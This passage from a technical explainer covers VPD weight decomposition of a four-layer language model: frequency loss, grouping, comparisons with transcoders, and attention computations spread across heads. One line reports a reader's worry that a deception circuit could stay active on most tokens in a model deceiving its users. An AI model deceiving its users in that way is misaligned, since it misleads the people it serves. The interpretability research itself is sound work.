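The frequency loss corrects this by growing slightly faster than the number of times a piece is used. Suppose one piece serves two circuits, each used eight times in a batch. Leaving out the constant 1/BT and taking every importance as 0 or 1, the two losses are:

| | Importance loss | Frequency loss |
|---|---|---|
| One piece, used 16 times | 16 | 16 log₂ 17 ≈ 65 |
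| Two pieces, used 8 times each | 8 + 8 = 16 | 2 × 8 log₂ 9 ≈ 51 |

Splitting the piece does not change the importance loss but lowers the frequency loss by about a fifth. For a group of eight ping-pong circuits, each used eight times, the frequency loss falls from 385 to 203.

The penalty can split a piece such as u vᵀ only if the parts can still be removed separately, which requires each part to have almost no effect on the output when the other is in use. This is true in the ping-pong network because the negative bias silences the unused targets. A mechanism that does the same thing for every input is usually harder to divide, although the penalty might still split one whose inputs lie along clearly separate directions.

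The logarithm comes from an argument about description length. Suppose one stores a subcomponent's numbers with b bits of precision. The rounding error shrinks in proportion to 2^(−b), and for small errors the damage to each prediction grows as some power n of that error. If the subcomponent is important f times in a batch, the total damage is proportional to

f × 2^(−nb)

Keeping the total below a fixed limit requires b to grow as (1/n) log₂ f. With n = 2, each doubling of f adds half a bit to b. A piece that the model uses more often therefore needs a longer description per use, which gives a total description length of roughly f log₂ f. However, Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose this form largely by trying alternatives.

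Rank and frequency are only substitutes for the simplicity of a subcomponent's computation, for which the team knows of no general measure. VPD optimizes for a short description of the weights that matter on each input, while the goal of interpretability is a short description of the computation, and the two can differ. For example, a subcomponent that feeds one neuron and a subcomponent that feeds 3,000 both have rank one, but the effect of the second passes through 3,000 nonlinearities. The frequency loss addresses one way in which rank can mislead, and the team expects that there may be others.

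### Grouping subcomponents into components

SPD left researchers to group subcomponents into mechanisms themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues supply an algorithm that groups them after training. It tries to minimize APD's description length, summed over all tokens, and approximates a component's rank by the number of subcomponents in it. A component counts as important whenever any of its subcomponents has an importance above 0.01.

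The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group. At each step it calculates how merging each pair of groups would change the cost, then picks a pair at random, strongly favoring the merges that lower the cost most. The randomness helps it avoid getting stuck with a poor early choice. It continues until everything is in one group, then goes back to the point at which merging stopped lowering the cost.

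As in APD, the weight on rank, α, determines how much two subcomponents must overlap to merge. With 10,000 groups and α = 10, two subcomponents that are important equally often should merge if each is important at more than about 60% of the tokens where the other is. The team didn't tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because most subcomponents were understandable individually.

Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* provides some independent support for grouping subcomponents that are important together. It compared ten ways of measuring which subcomponents belong together, using 20 published decompositions of toy models with known mechanisms. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, shared causal importance scored 0.99, while the best gradient-based measure scored 0.25. The result depended on the threshold used to round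 importances, with a score of 0.98 at 0.1 but only 0.76 at 0.01, the team's default. These scores also depend on knowing the number of groups in advance, which nobody knows for a language model.

A more serious limitation is that the algorithm compares importances only at the same token. In the earlier example of an induction head, the key subcomponent would be important at "Lovelace" and the query subcomponent at the second "Ada". They work together, but if they are never important at the same token, their importances don't overlap and the algorithm has no basis for grouping them. Attention connects different tokens, so many of its mechanisms may have this form.

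Because VPD groups subcomponents only after training, its adversarial search is also stricter than it should be. The search should weaken two subcomponents of the same mechanism by the same amount, but it can keep one and remove the other. Training may then have to mark both as important on inputs where the mechanism isn't needed. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that later methods could form the groups during training and use them to restrict the masks.

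## What VPD found in a language model, compared with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the four-layer model on about 52 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. VPD splits 28 million of the model's 67 million weights.

### Live subcomponents

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were live at the end of training, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. The exact cut-off usually matters little, because the averages of live and dead subcomponents tend to be clearly separated. On an average token, 205 subcomponents, about 2% of the live ones, have a causal importance above zero. Specifying these 205 takes at most 790,000 numbers, compared with 28 million for the full matrices.

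| Layer | Live subcomponents | Important on an average token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

None of the 24 matrices can have a rank above 768, so singular value decomposition would give at most 768 pieces for each. A higher count in any matrix would show VPD finding more pieces than an ordinary factorisation can. Bushnaq and colleagues break the count down by matrix for the attention part of layer 1, where every matrix is 768 × 768:

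| Matrix in layer 1 | Subcomponents at the start | Live at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 512 | 15 |
| Key | 512 | 48 |
| Value | 1,024 | 226 |
| Output | 1,024 | 97 |

All four counts are far below 768. By subtraction, the two MLP matrices in this layer have 462 live subcomponents between them, so neither has more than 768.

The totals for the other layers don't show whether any single matrix has more than 768 live subcomponents. Layer 0 has the most live subcomponents, but its six matrices could have up to 4,096 in total without any of them exceeding 768. The whole model has little more than half as many live subcomponents as the 18,432 pieces that singular value decomposition would give if every matrix had full rank.

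These figures also don't settle the forum dispute over whether such methods can find more live pieces than a matrix's larger dimension. Layer 1's counts are far below that limit. The query, key and first MLP matrices couldn't have exceeded it in any layer, because they started with no more subcomponents than their larger dimension. Layer 1 may also be a poor example, since Bushnaq and colleagues suspect its decomposition is "somewhat pathological".

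### What the counts say about superposition

The model could still have superposition despite low subcomponent counts, because a subcomponent is a piece of computation that can serve many features. In the SPD experiments, a matrix that copied five overlapping features unchanged needed only two subcomponents, because it treated all five the same way.

The residual stream looks much more crowded. Each decomposed matrix either reads from the stream or writes to it, so every live subcomponent has one direction there. That makes 9,972 directions in a 768-dimensional space, so most of them must overlap with others.

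Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition requires both overlap and a single decoder that can read each feature back to a stated accuracy. Nobody has shown that one decoder can do this for the 9,972 directions, and many of them could belong to the same feature, read by several matrices in several layers. Shi and colleagues give a similar warning about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), citing the release of Gemma Scope, a large open collection of SAEs, which notes that 30 million latents would not establish that a model has 30 million features.

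Interference should be visible as subcomponents that respond to an input without mattering to the output. To track this, Bushnaq and colleagues measure a subcomponent's response separately from its causal importance, as

a = |u| (v · x)

where x is the input to the matrix. A subcomponent can have a large response and an importance near zero if later parts of the network suppress its effect. Because of superposition, the team expects more responses than important ones.

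### How well the pieces reproduce the model

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with different subcomponents switched off and measured its loss on held-out text. The original model's loss is 2.71, which means it gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 6.7%.

Small differences in loss are hard to judge, so the paper also reports the pretraining compute recovered. This is the share of the original model's training compute that was needed to reach the masked model's loss. A score of 10% means that the masked model predicts only as well as the original did a tenth of the way through training.

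| What stays on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant subcomponents randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Every subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
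| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing the remainder raises the loss by only 0.01, so the subcomponents contain nearly everything the model uses. This small increase is still equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute, because the loss falls very slowly late in training.

Keeping only the important subcomponents lowers the average probability of the correct token to 5.3%. Random masks do less damage because they leave the unimportant subcomponents partly on. If the unimportant subcomponents made no difference, the loss in both cases would equal the full set's 2.72. Keeping only about 205 subcomponents per token therefore removes something the model uses, although the masked model mostly produces text similar to the original's.

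Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one comparable figure, 10% for the GPT-4 SAE, which replaced a single layer. VPD recovers 8% to 27% with all 24 matrices masked. This favours VPD, but the percentage depends on how flat each model's loss curve was at the end of training, and the two models differ greatly in size.

### Longer searches for damaging masks

To test mechanistic faithfulness, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging masks on 128 held-out passages, giving the search more and more steps.

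| Steps in the search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore far worse than uniform guessing, even though each subcomponent's predicted importance limits how much the search can weaken it. For scale, Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting all the matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67.

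Some of this damage may come from noise in inactive circuits. The team doesn't think a decomposition should have to withstand that noise, but it does think decompositions could be substantially more robust. One proposal is to direct the search towards subcomponents that are important for other passages in the same batch, which would test more directly whether explanations of different passages can be combined.

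The adversarial search improved the decomposition. An otherwise identical run without it had a higher loss, especially when the unimportant subcomponents were almost fully ablated.

### Three ways to count active pieces

To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of the model's MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active pieces. They trained both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. A transcoder latent and a VPD subcomponent are different kinds of object, so they counted active pieces in three ways:

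- Pieces per module, which means latents per transcoder or subcomponents per weight matrix.
- Pieces per reconstructed MLP output. This allows for VPD's use of two matrices per MLP, and for cross-layer latents that affect several layers.
- Total parameters in the active pieces. A per-layer latent has 1,536 numbers and an MLP subcomponent has 3,840. A cross-layer latent that reads from the first layer and writes to all four also has 3,840.

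At the same sparsity, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each MLP's output. This held for all three ways of counting sparsity. But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, which the test also measures, and this gives it an advantage. VPD also trained on 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for the transcoders.

### Transcoders trained on the model's predictions

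Bushnaq and colleagues then retrained the transcoders to preserve the final predictions, as VPD does. With this objective, it matters what each transcoder receives as input, and they trained and tested transcoders under three arrangements:

- Errors carried forward: all four MLPs are replaced, and each transcoder's input includes the errors of earlier ones.
- Clean inputs: all four are replaced, but each transcoder receives the input that the original model would have supplied.
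- Single layer: only one MLP is replaced at a time.

If a transcoder really computed what its MLP computes, it should do about equally well under all three. The per-layer transcoders didn't, as the increases in loss show:

| Method | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, errors carried forward | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 (clean inputs) |
| Transcoders, clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 (errors carried forward) |
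| Transcoders, single layer | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 (all four at once) |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD when the test matches their training. Under a different arrangement, their loss increase was 3 to 20 times as large, while VPD's results barely changed. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern as the other transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors. VPD's loss increases in these tests are larger than the 0.23 for keeping only the important subcomponents across the whole model, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

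VPD may be stable because its pieces are parts of the original matrices and act through the model's own neurons, which the team considers the more fundamental reason. It may also be stable because it trains with random groups of matrices masked, so its training includes conditions like those in all three tests. A transcoder trained on a mixture of the three arrangements might be more stable too, but the comparison doesn't include one.

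The VPD team ran both comparisons, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Shi and colleagues describe how this may have affected earlier rankings of transcoders and SAEs. The developers of transcoders found them as good as SAEs or better, while the Gemma Scope team found them strictly worse in six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Both groups mentioned uneven tuning as a possible cause. In the VPD comparison, at least, an experienced researcher trained the transcoders. Bart Bussmann co-invented BatchTopK, the rule they use to select active latents.

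### Whether people can understand the pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues measured interpretability with an odd-one-out test, in which a language model has to pick out the text that doesn't activate a subcomponent. Cao and colleagues later used a similar test.

VPD scored much better when the team counted a subcomponent as active only if its importance was at least 0.1 than when it counted any importance above zero. With the 0.1 threshold, VPD did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than those trained on the final predictions. The team justifies the threshold by noting that dropping the weaker importances raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. That seems reasonable, but the average of 205 subcomponents per token includes those weak activations, which are less coherent.

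Some of the coherence the test measures may come from the transformer that predicts VPD's importances, not from the subcomponents themselves. That transformer is large and takes the whole passage as input, including later tokens, whereas a transcoder latent is a simple function of one activation vector.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote short labels for the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents, using up to 30 examples of each. One subcomponent in layer 1 has a label about closing brackets in code and mathematics. Others nearby have labels such as "fires universally on most tokens" and "lack of clear pattern". The labels can be wrong. The team found two subcomponents that tend to activate just after the first token of a text, a role their labels did not describe.

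### Feature splitting

VPD's clearest advantage over transcoders is that starting with more subcomponents doesn't produce more live ones. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, or roughly 19,000 to 156,000. The number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. Nearly all the transcoders' latents were live at both dictionary sizes, so the number of live latents grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary.

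This test counts a subcomponent as live if it activates at least once per million tokens, so the original run has fewer live subcomponents here than the 9,972 reported earlier. The team saw the same pattern in every other model it decomposed with SPD or VPD, including toy models and a two-layer language model trained on simple stories.

The number of pieces could stay constant even if larger runs split some pieces and dropped others. To check for this, the team looked for pieces from a small run that had more than one match in a large run, where a match means that their output directions have a cosine similarity above 0.5. For per-layer transcoders, 57% of the latents in the small dictionary had more than one match in the large one, compared with 2.7% of the pieces for VPD.

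The second figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks. When two VPD runs differ only in their random seed, a subcomponent's best match in the other run has an average similarity of just 0.48. Many subcomponents therefore probably have no match above 0.5, so they can't have two. Bushnaq and colleagues got similar results with thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, which strengthens the evidence somewhat, but the constant count is still better evidence.

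### Different random seeds

If a network has one correct set of parts, different runs of a method should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds, matched each part found in one run with the most similar part in another, and averaged the cosine similarities.

| Pieces compared | Average similarity of best match |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, usual training | 0.81 |
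| Cross-layer transcoder, usual training | 0.61 |
| VPD, input directions v | 0.52 |
| VPD, output directions u | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| VPD, groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, single directions before training | 0.13 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents before training | 0.01 |

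The similarity between two rank-one matrices is the similarity between their u's multiplied by the similarity between their v's. Two subcomponents with a similarity of 0.7 in each direction therefore score only 0.49, so comparing transcoder latents with VPD's single directions is fairer. Even in that comparison, VPD is much less consistent than transcoders trained in the usual way.

Training on the final predictions seems to be part of the reason, since it also makes transcoders less consistent. Shi and colleagues report a similar result for SAEs, whose latents differed between seeds when the only objective was to preserve the model's output. A method that reproduces internal activations is more constrained, but some of what it reproduces may be irrelevant. In one example from Shi and colleagues, an ordinary SAE used 593 latents around a single direction that had almost no effect on the output.

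VPD doesn't normally train on internal activations, because the team regards part of their content as noise from superposition. It still reproduces them fairly well, with an error of 0.41, compared with 0.33 in a run that trained on them directly.

Some disagreement between seeds is harmless, because many different sets of subcomponents can add up to the same mechanism when its rank is above one. Grouping the subcomponents should remove this kind of disagreement, but the groups score only 0.32, so either the grouping or the decomposition itself must also vary between seeds.

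Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these results. They suggest that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions, in which case mechanistic faithfulness matters more than agreement between runs. A faithful decomposition may be enough for someone who wants to edit a model, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants a complete list of the model's parts, because another run could give a noticeably different list.

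### Interactions at the neurons

Subcomponents of an MLP's first matrix combine inside the neurons' nonlinearity. If most of them strongly affected one another there, studying them individually would explain little. The team made a rough estimate of how much subcomponent c′ interferes with subcomponent c:

I(c, c′) = ( Σᵢ |u_c,i| |u_c′,i| / Σᵢ u_c,i² ) × ( Σ_t |g_c a_c| |g_c′ a_c′| / Σ_t (g_c a_c)² )

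The first factor measures how much the two subcomponents overlap in the neurons i they write to, and the second measures how much they overlap in the tokens t on which they are important and strongly active. The value is 1 when a subcomponent is compared with itself.

In layer 0, most values were much smaller than 1. Many of the larger ones were between subcomponents in the same group, or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. This pattern would make the interactions easier to describe. Layer 1 had many more large values, which is one reason the team distrusts its decomposition there. But the measure is crude and doesn't show whether an interaction changes the model's output.

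### Scale and outside assessments

When VPD's developers announced it in May 2026, they called it more or less ready for models that people care about. In their paper, they were more cautious and expected further problems to appear at larger scales. One drawback is that the importance predictor is already far larger than the model itself and will probably have to grow for larger models.

Cao and colleagues are harsher, calling the four-layer model a toy and saying that in larger models VPD's pieces are uninterpretable and work poorly for editing. The chance-level scores in their tests support the claim that the pieces are uninterpretable. But like Yan and colleagues, they were proposing a rival method and ran VPD on single matrices. Both sets of results are evidence that VPD is hard to transfer to new settings, though they don't show how it would perform on all the matrices of a larger model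 if tuned as carefully as its developers tuned it.

A reader of the announcement was also concerned that VPD relies on each piece mattering on only a few tokens. The reader argued that the circuits most worth finding, such as one for deception, might be active much of the time in a model that was deceiving its users. One of VPD's designers replied that the method can find pieces that matter on almost every token, and had done so in this model's attention layers. The designer conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if all of them were used on every token.

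## Attention computations spread across heads

The comparison between VPD and transcoders covered only the model's MLPs, because transcoders don't replace attention. VPD also splits the attention matrices, and it ignores the boundaries between heads. Bushnaq and colleagues used this to study layer 1, where earlier researchers would have started from the six heads.

A query subcomponent u vᵀ reads one direction v in the residual stream. Its output vector u has a block of 128 numbers for each of the six heads, so one subcomponent can act in all of them at once. None of the query or key subcomponents in layer 1 lies entirely within one head, though some have most of their weight in one or two. This is only weak evidence that heads share computations, because a subcomponent can have some weight in a head without changing where that head attends.

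### Attention scores as sums over pairs

An attention score depends on the query and key matrices together, so its natural parts are pairs of subcomponents. The model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, which makes the score depend on the distance τ = i − j between the two tokens. Write R_τ for that rotation and h for the head. Leaving out a constant factor, the score is

score_h(i, j) = xᵢᵀ (W_Q^h)ᵀ R_τ W_K^h xⱼ

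Replacing each matrix with the sum of its subcomponents gives

score_h(i, j) = Σ_c Σ_c′ (v_c · xᵢ) (u_c^h · R_τ u_c′^h) (v_c′ · xⱼ)

where c runs over the query subcomponents and c′ over the key subcomponents. The first factor measures how strongly the current token activates the query subcomponent, and the last does the same for the earlier token and the key subcomponent. The middle factor depends only on the weights, the head and the distance. With 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, layer 1 has 720 live pairs. The sum is exact only if it also includes the dead subcomponents and the remainders.

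Here is a small example with invented numbers. In "it surely is", suppose a head at "is" has to choose between "surely", one token back, and "it", two tokens back. It has two query subcomponents. One is always on and has a value of 2, and the other responds to verbs like "is" and has a value of 3. It also has two key subcomponents. One is always on with a value of 1, and the other has a value of 2 on "it" and 0 on "surely". Each entry below multiplies the three factors in order:

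| Query and key subcomponents | Score for "surely" | Score for "it" |
|---|---|---|
| Always on, always on | 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3.0 | 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.0 |
| Always on, "it" | 0 | 2 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Verb, always on | 3 × (−0.1) × 1 = −0.3 | 3 × (−0.1) × 1 = −0.3 |
| Verb, "it" | 0 | 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3.0 |
| Total | 2.7 | 4.1 |

If these are the only two tokens, softmax gives "it" 80% of the attention. Without the last pair, the score for "it" falls to 1.1 and its share to 17%. The first pair raises the scores of recent tokens, and the last raises the score of a particular word.

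The score only partly explains the attention pattern, because softmax makes each token's attention weight depend on the scores of all the tokens. Christensen and Smith point out that removing every pair would make all the scores zero, so the head would still attend to every token equally.

To find pairs worth studying, Bushnaq and colleagues first looked at the middle factor for every pair, head and distance. They scaled it by the lengths of the two v's and gave it the sign that the pair usually has when both subcomponents matter. They then calculated the full products on real text.

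### Attention to recent tokens

Researchers usually find a previous-token head by measuring each head's average attention to the previous token. In layer 1, this picks out head 1 (counting from 0), which puts about 60% of its attention on that token. Several other heads in the layer also attend to it substantially. A researcher studying one head at a time would label head 1 as the previous-token head and perhaps mention some weaker ones.

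The decomposition gives a simpler account. Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 have the largest weights in their matrices and matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. In head 1 and other heads, their interaction is strongest at short distances and weak or negative further back. Ablating query subcomponent 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had strongly attended to them. Removing only this pair's contribution to the attention scores had the same effect on the example prompts.

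Ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference to the average attention, but this is a weaker control than it seems, because most of the others matter on only a fraction of tokens and could hardly change an average over all tokens. The direct result for subcomponent 316 is still strong evidence that a single direction in the residual stream drives recent-token attention in most of the layer's heads.

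It is much less clear what information the heads then move. The team compared the parts of the stream that each head's OV matrices read from and write to, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary. The parts that different heads read from overlapped as much as expected for random matrices or slightly less, while the parts they write to overlapped as much as expected or slightly more. The heads may be copying different information from the same recent tokens, which would let the layer carry more than one head can. But the effects are very weak, and unrelated heads would also be expected to show near-random overlap.

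### Attention to syntax boundaries

Query subcomponent 316 also interacts with key subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words such as "the" and "and". The key subcomponent matters on 16% of tokens. In most heads the interaction is stronger at longer distances, so the pair draws attention back to an earlier boundary in the text. The range differs between heads:

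| Head | Attention to boundary tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | A few tokens back |
| 1 | From a boundary token to itself |
| 2 | Mild, and only in the very recent past |
| 3 | Less clear, to fewer kinds of boundary and usually nearby |
| 4 | Many tokens back |

Someone studying the heads individually could notice most of these patterns, but would probably describe head 4 as a punctuation head and head 1 as a previous-token head with an unrelated second function. The decomposition instead suggests one rule that applies at different ranges. The evidence is weaker than for recent tokens because it comes from inspecting the pair's contributions on example prompts, with no comparable ablation.

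At least 17 value subcomponents on the OV side tend to matter on the same tokens as key subcomponent 119, and many of these respond to punctuation themselves. The heads again read from rather different parts of the residual stream, but write to somewhat more similar parts than random matrices would. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that later layers might use the information to close brackets or continue a list. Confirming this would require tracing how those layers use it.

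### "It is" and "there is"

Both of these pairs include a query subcomponent that is nearly always on. The third case involves query subcomponent 308, which is more selective. It responds strongly to most verbs that link a subject to a description, such as "is", "seems" and "remains", but it is usually causally important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. In "she is", for example, it can be highly active and still have no causal importance.

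This is because subcomponent 308 interacts most strongly with key subcomponents 218, which responds to "it", and 485, which responds to "there", "here" and, to a lesser extent, "it". Without one of these words earlier in the text, the query has nothing to match and barely affects the attention. Both query-key pairs detect "it is", but only the second detects "there is". They are crude detectors, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

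These interactions are strongest in head 3, weaker in head 5, and almost absent elsewhere, so a head-by-head study could have found this behaviour by looking closely at head 3. The decomposition also distinguishes two overlapping rules within the head and separates both from whatever else the head does.

When either key subcomponent matters on a token, the same four value subcomponents are the most likely to matter too. A fifth matters mainly when key subcomponent 485 does. These value subcomponents seem to carry both grammatical information and content. But mattering on the same tokens as the key subcomponents doesn't show that they carry the information this attention computation selects, especially since they span several heads.

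### How much of this is superposition

A subcomponent that spans six heads can also be written as six pieces, one for each head:

u vᵀ = Σ_h u^h vᵀ

where u^h keeps head h's block of u and sets the rest to zero. The six pieces share the input direction v, but each head can do something different with it. VPD's importance loss counts the combined subcomponent once and the separate pieces six times, so it favours combining heads whenever they read the same direction on the same tokens. Recent-token attention could therefore be a single mechanism, or six similar ones that happen to use the same signal. That signal is on almost everywhere, so the pair may do little more than give each head its own fixed preference for nearby tokens.

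All three cases also come from layer 1, and the team suspects that this layer's decomposition is somewhat pathological. In Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted decompositions of the same model, results from two random seeds matched slightly less closely on the directions that query and key subcomponents write to than on other directions. Vigouroux and Sharkey take this to mean that the method constrains the attention pattern's internal representations less tightly.

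Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term "attention head superposition" for a layer that performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over, which may not happen in general. They don't apply the term to their findings, since heads can share a computation without the layer having more computations than heads.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, reached a similarly cautious position by studying heads one at a time. They built a tool for this and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they found an early head with three unrelated functions. It attended between the two tokens of a year such as 1776, between the parts of a long word, and from one newline to the previous one. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three functions.

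This head does not necessarily involve superposition. An attention head has many output directions, so it can write the results of different jobs in different directions, and later layers can tell them apart. A neuron has only one output direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell which of its meanings applies.

Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are in superposition across heads, but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They want to find a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. The VPD cases probably don't qualify, because recent-token and punctuation attention are both fairly easy to see in individual heads. These cases are better evidence that computations don't line up well with individual heads than that attention computes in superposition.

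### Splitting the activations instead

Kamath and colleagues also turn attention scores into sums over pairs, but they split the residual stream instead of the weights. If the latents of a sparse autoencoder have values z and directions d, the score is

score_h(i, j) = Σ_a Σ_b z_a(i) z_b(j) ( d_aᵀ (W_Q^h)ᵀ W_K^h d_b ) + terms for biases and errors

Each term is the contribution of a pair of latents, one at the current token and one at the earlier token. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to a connection between latents, so researchers can choose which heads to examine.

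This fills the gap in the "Aunt Sally" example. At the second "Aunt", the heads that copy "Sally" attend partly to any name and partly to the name of an aunt or uncle. Suppressing the aunt-or-uncle latents on the key side made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict generic aunt names. The team had to intervene on about 3–10% of the model's heads because other heads otherwise compensated. When the team held those other heads' attention patterns fixed, fewer than half as many interventions were enough.

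The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend to "banana" if the stated colour fits, and others attend to it if the colour doesn't. The model doesn't seem to work out the colour first and then compare it with the question. Changing the latents for yellow and red on the query side flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No".

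This method works on a much larger model than VPD has decomposed, and its pairs have readable labels. But each explanation applies to one prompt and depends on the quality of the autoencoder. On the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, error terms hid how the model recognised the correct date. The method keeps the original heads as units, so it can list the heads involved in a behaviour but not replace them with better units. It also doesn't automatically identify tokens that get little attention because others score higher in the softmax. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a related method that looks for the parts of query-key space that hold particular features, and measures how much of each attention score those parts leave unexplained.

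Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) does replace the heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a substitute with thousands of small heads to predict each attention layer's output. Each small head reads one direction and writes one direction:

output(i) = Σ_h w_h ( Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ^h (v_h · xⱼ) )

where the outer sum includes only the most active heads at each token. For Pythia-160M, they replaced the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000, of which 64 are active at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced 32 with about 32,000, of which 128 are active.

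Many of the new heads have narrow, interpretable functions. One head in Pythia continues repeated text only when the next word is "you", a function the original model splits almost equally between two heads. For the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

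About a quarter of the learned heads corresponded to several original heads. Lorsa can therefore find candidates for computations spread across heads in a model with 8 billion parameters. It is less useful for explaining why attention goes where it does. Performance dropped when He and colleagues simplified the query-key part, so they kept it at full size and had each group of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share one. Most of the learned heads were inactive, and the method can't combine computations across layers.

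In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested more directly whether attention computations are spread across heads. Their multi-token transcoders move each latent between tokens using a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each latent to a single head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active latents to reach the same error, and the latents became harder to interpret. They took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. But a mixture of patterns is more flexible than any single pattern, so some of the improvement would be expected even without superposition. The method also reuses the original attention patterns, so it can't explain how they form.

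Lorsa and multi-token transcoders allow each piece only one output direction. Luger and colleagues point out that such methods split a single behaviour with many output directions, such as a head copying any repeated word, into many pieces. VPD has the same restriction on each value and output subcomponent, although it can in principle group them afterwards.

VPD's advantage is that its query-key pairs are parts of the original weights, can span heads, and apply to every prompt. The evidence so far comes from a much smaller model, with only three behaviours studied in any detail.

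### Does weight decomposition suit any architecture?

Bushnaq and colleagues say that parameter decomposition can readily be applied to any architecture. Goodfire makes the same claim in its summary. In a narrow sense it is plausible, because a method that splits matrices and masks the pieces can run on any network that multiplies by matrices. Whether the resulting pieces are faithful and understandable is a separate question, and the evidence comes from a short list of networks:

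| Network | Method | Parts decomposed |
|---|---|---|
| Toy ReLU networks and residual MLPs | APD, SPD | Main weight matrices |
| Two-layer transformer with only attention | SPD | Query, key and value matrices |
| Four-layer language model | VPD | All 24 attention and MLP matrices |
| 12-layer language model | Targeted decomposition | 248 subcomponents, for two prompts |
| GPT-2 small | SPD | 96 active subcomponents, for two sentences |
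| GPT-2 small | ASPD | All 72 attention and MLP matrices |
| Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B | VPD, ASPD | One matrix in each |

In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey described the four-layer model as the largest with a full decomposition. Cao and colleagues' later decomposition of GPT-2 small covers more matrices, but their method doesn't require the pieces to sum to the original weights. Their work does show that query-key pairs can be useful in a larger model. In one head that helps GPT-2 choose the right name in a sentence, removing a single pair from the weights largely suppressed the head's characteristic attention pattern. But some pieces were too coarse, such as one that responded to any token following a name when the task required the token following a particular name.

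VPD doesn't completely decompose even the four-layer model, because it leaves out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. SPD and VPD also don't split the bias vectors that many networks add after their matrices. Biases look easier to include, because one can treat a bias as an extra column of the matrix, multiplied by a constant input of 1.

Moving from MLPs to attention also required importance predictors that use information from other tokens. Other architectures might need further changes, such as a way to decide which parts of an image should share a mask.

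None of the APD, SPD, VPD or targeted-decomposition papers covers a vision or biological model. The closest result is L3D's analysis of one block of an image classifier, which looked for directions in the weights without splitting the weights. Researchers have also applied singular value decomposition to attention heads in the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and found directions such as one for green in a head that handles colours. This shows that a vision model's weights have some interpretable structure, but the method analyses each head separately and doesn't test whether unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination.

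## Tracing circuits and editing weights with the decomposed parts

A prediction depends on every layer, so studying one attention layer at a time can't fully explain it. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore linked VPD's subcomponents into attribution graphs, like those researchers build from transcoders, to trace predictions from the input tokens to the output. They also rewrote one subcomponent by hand to see whether the model's behaviour would change as that subcomponent's apparent role suggested.

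### Measuring direct influence

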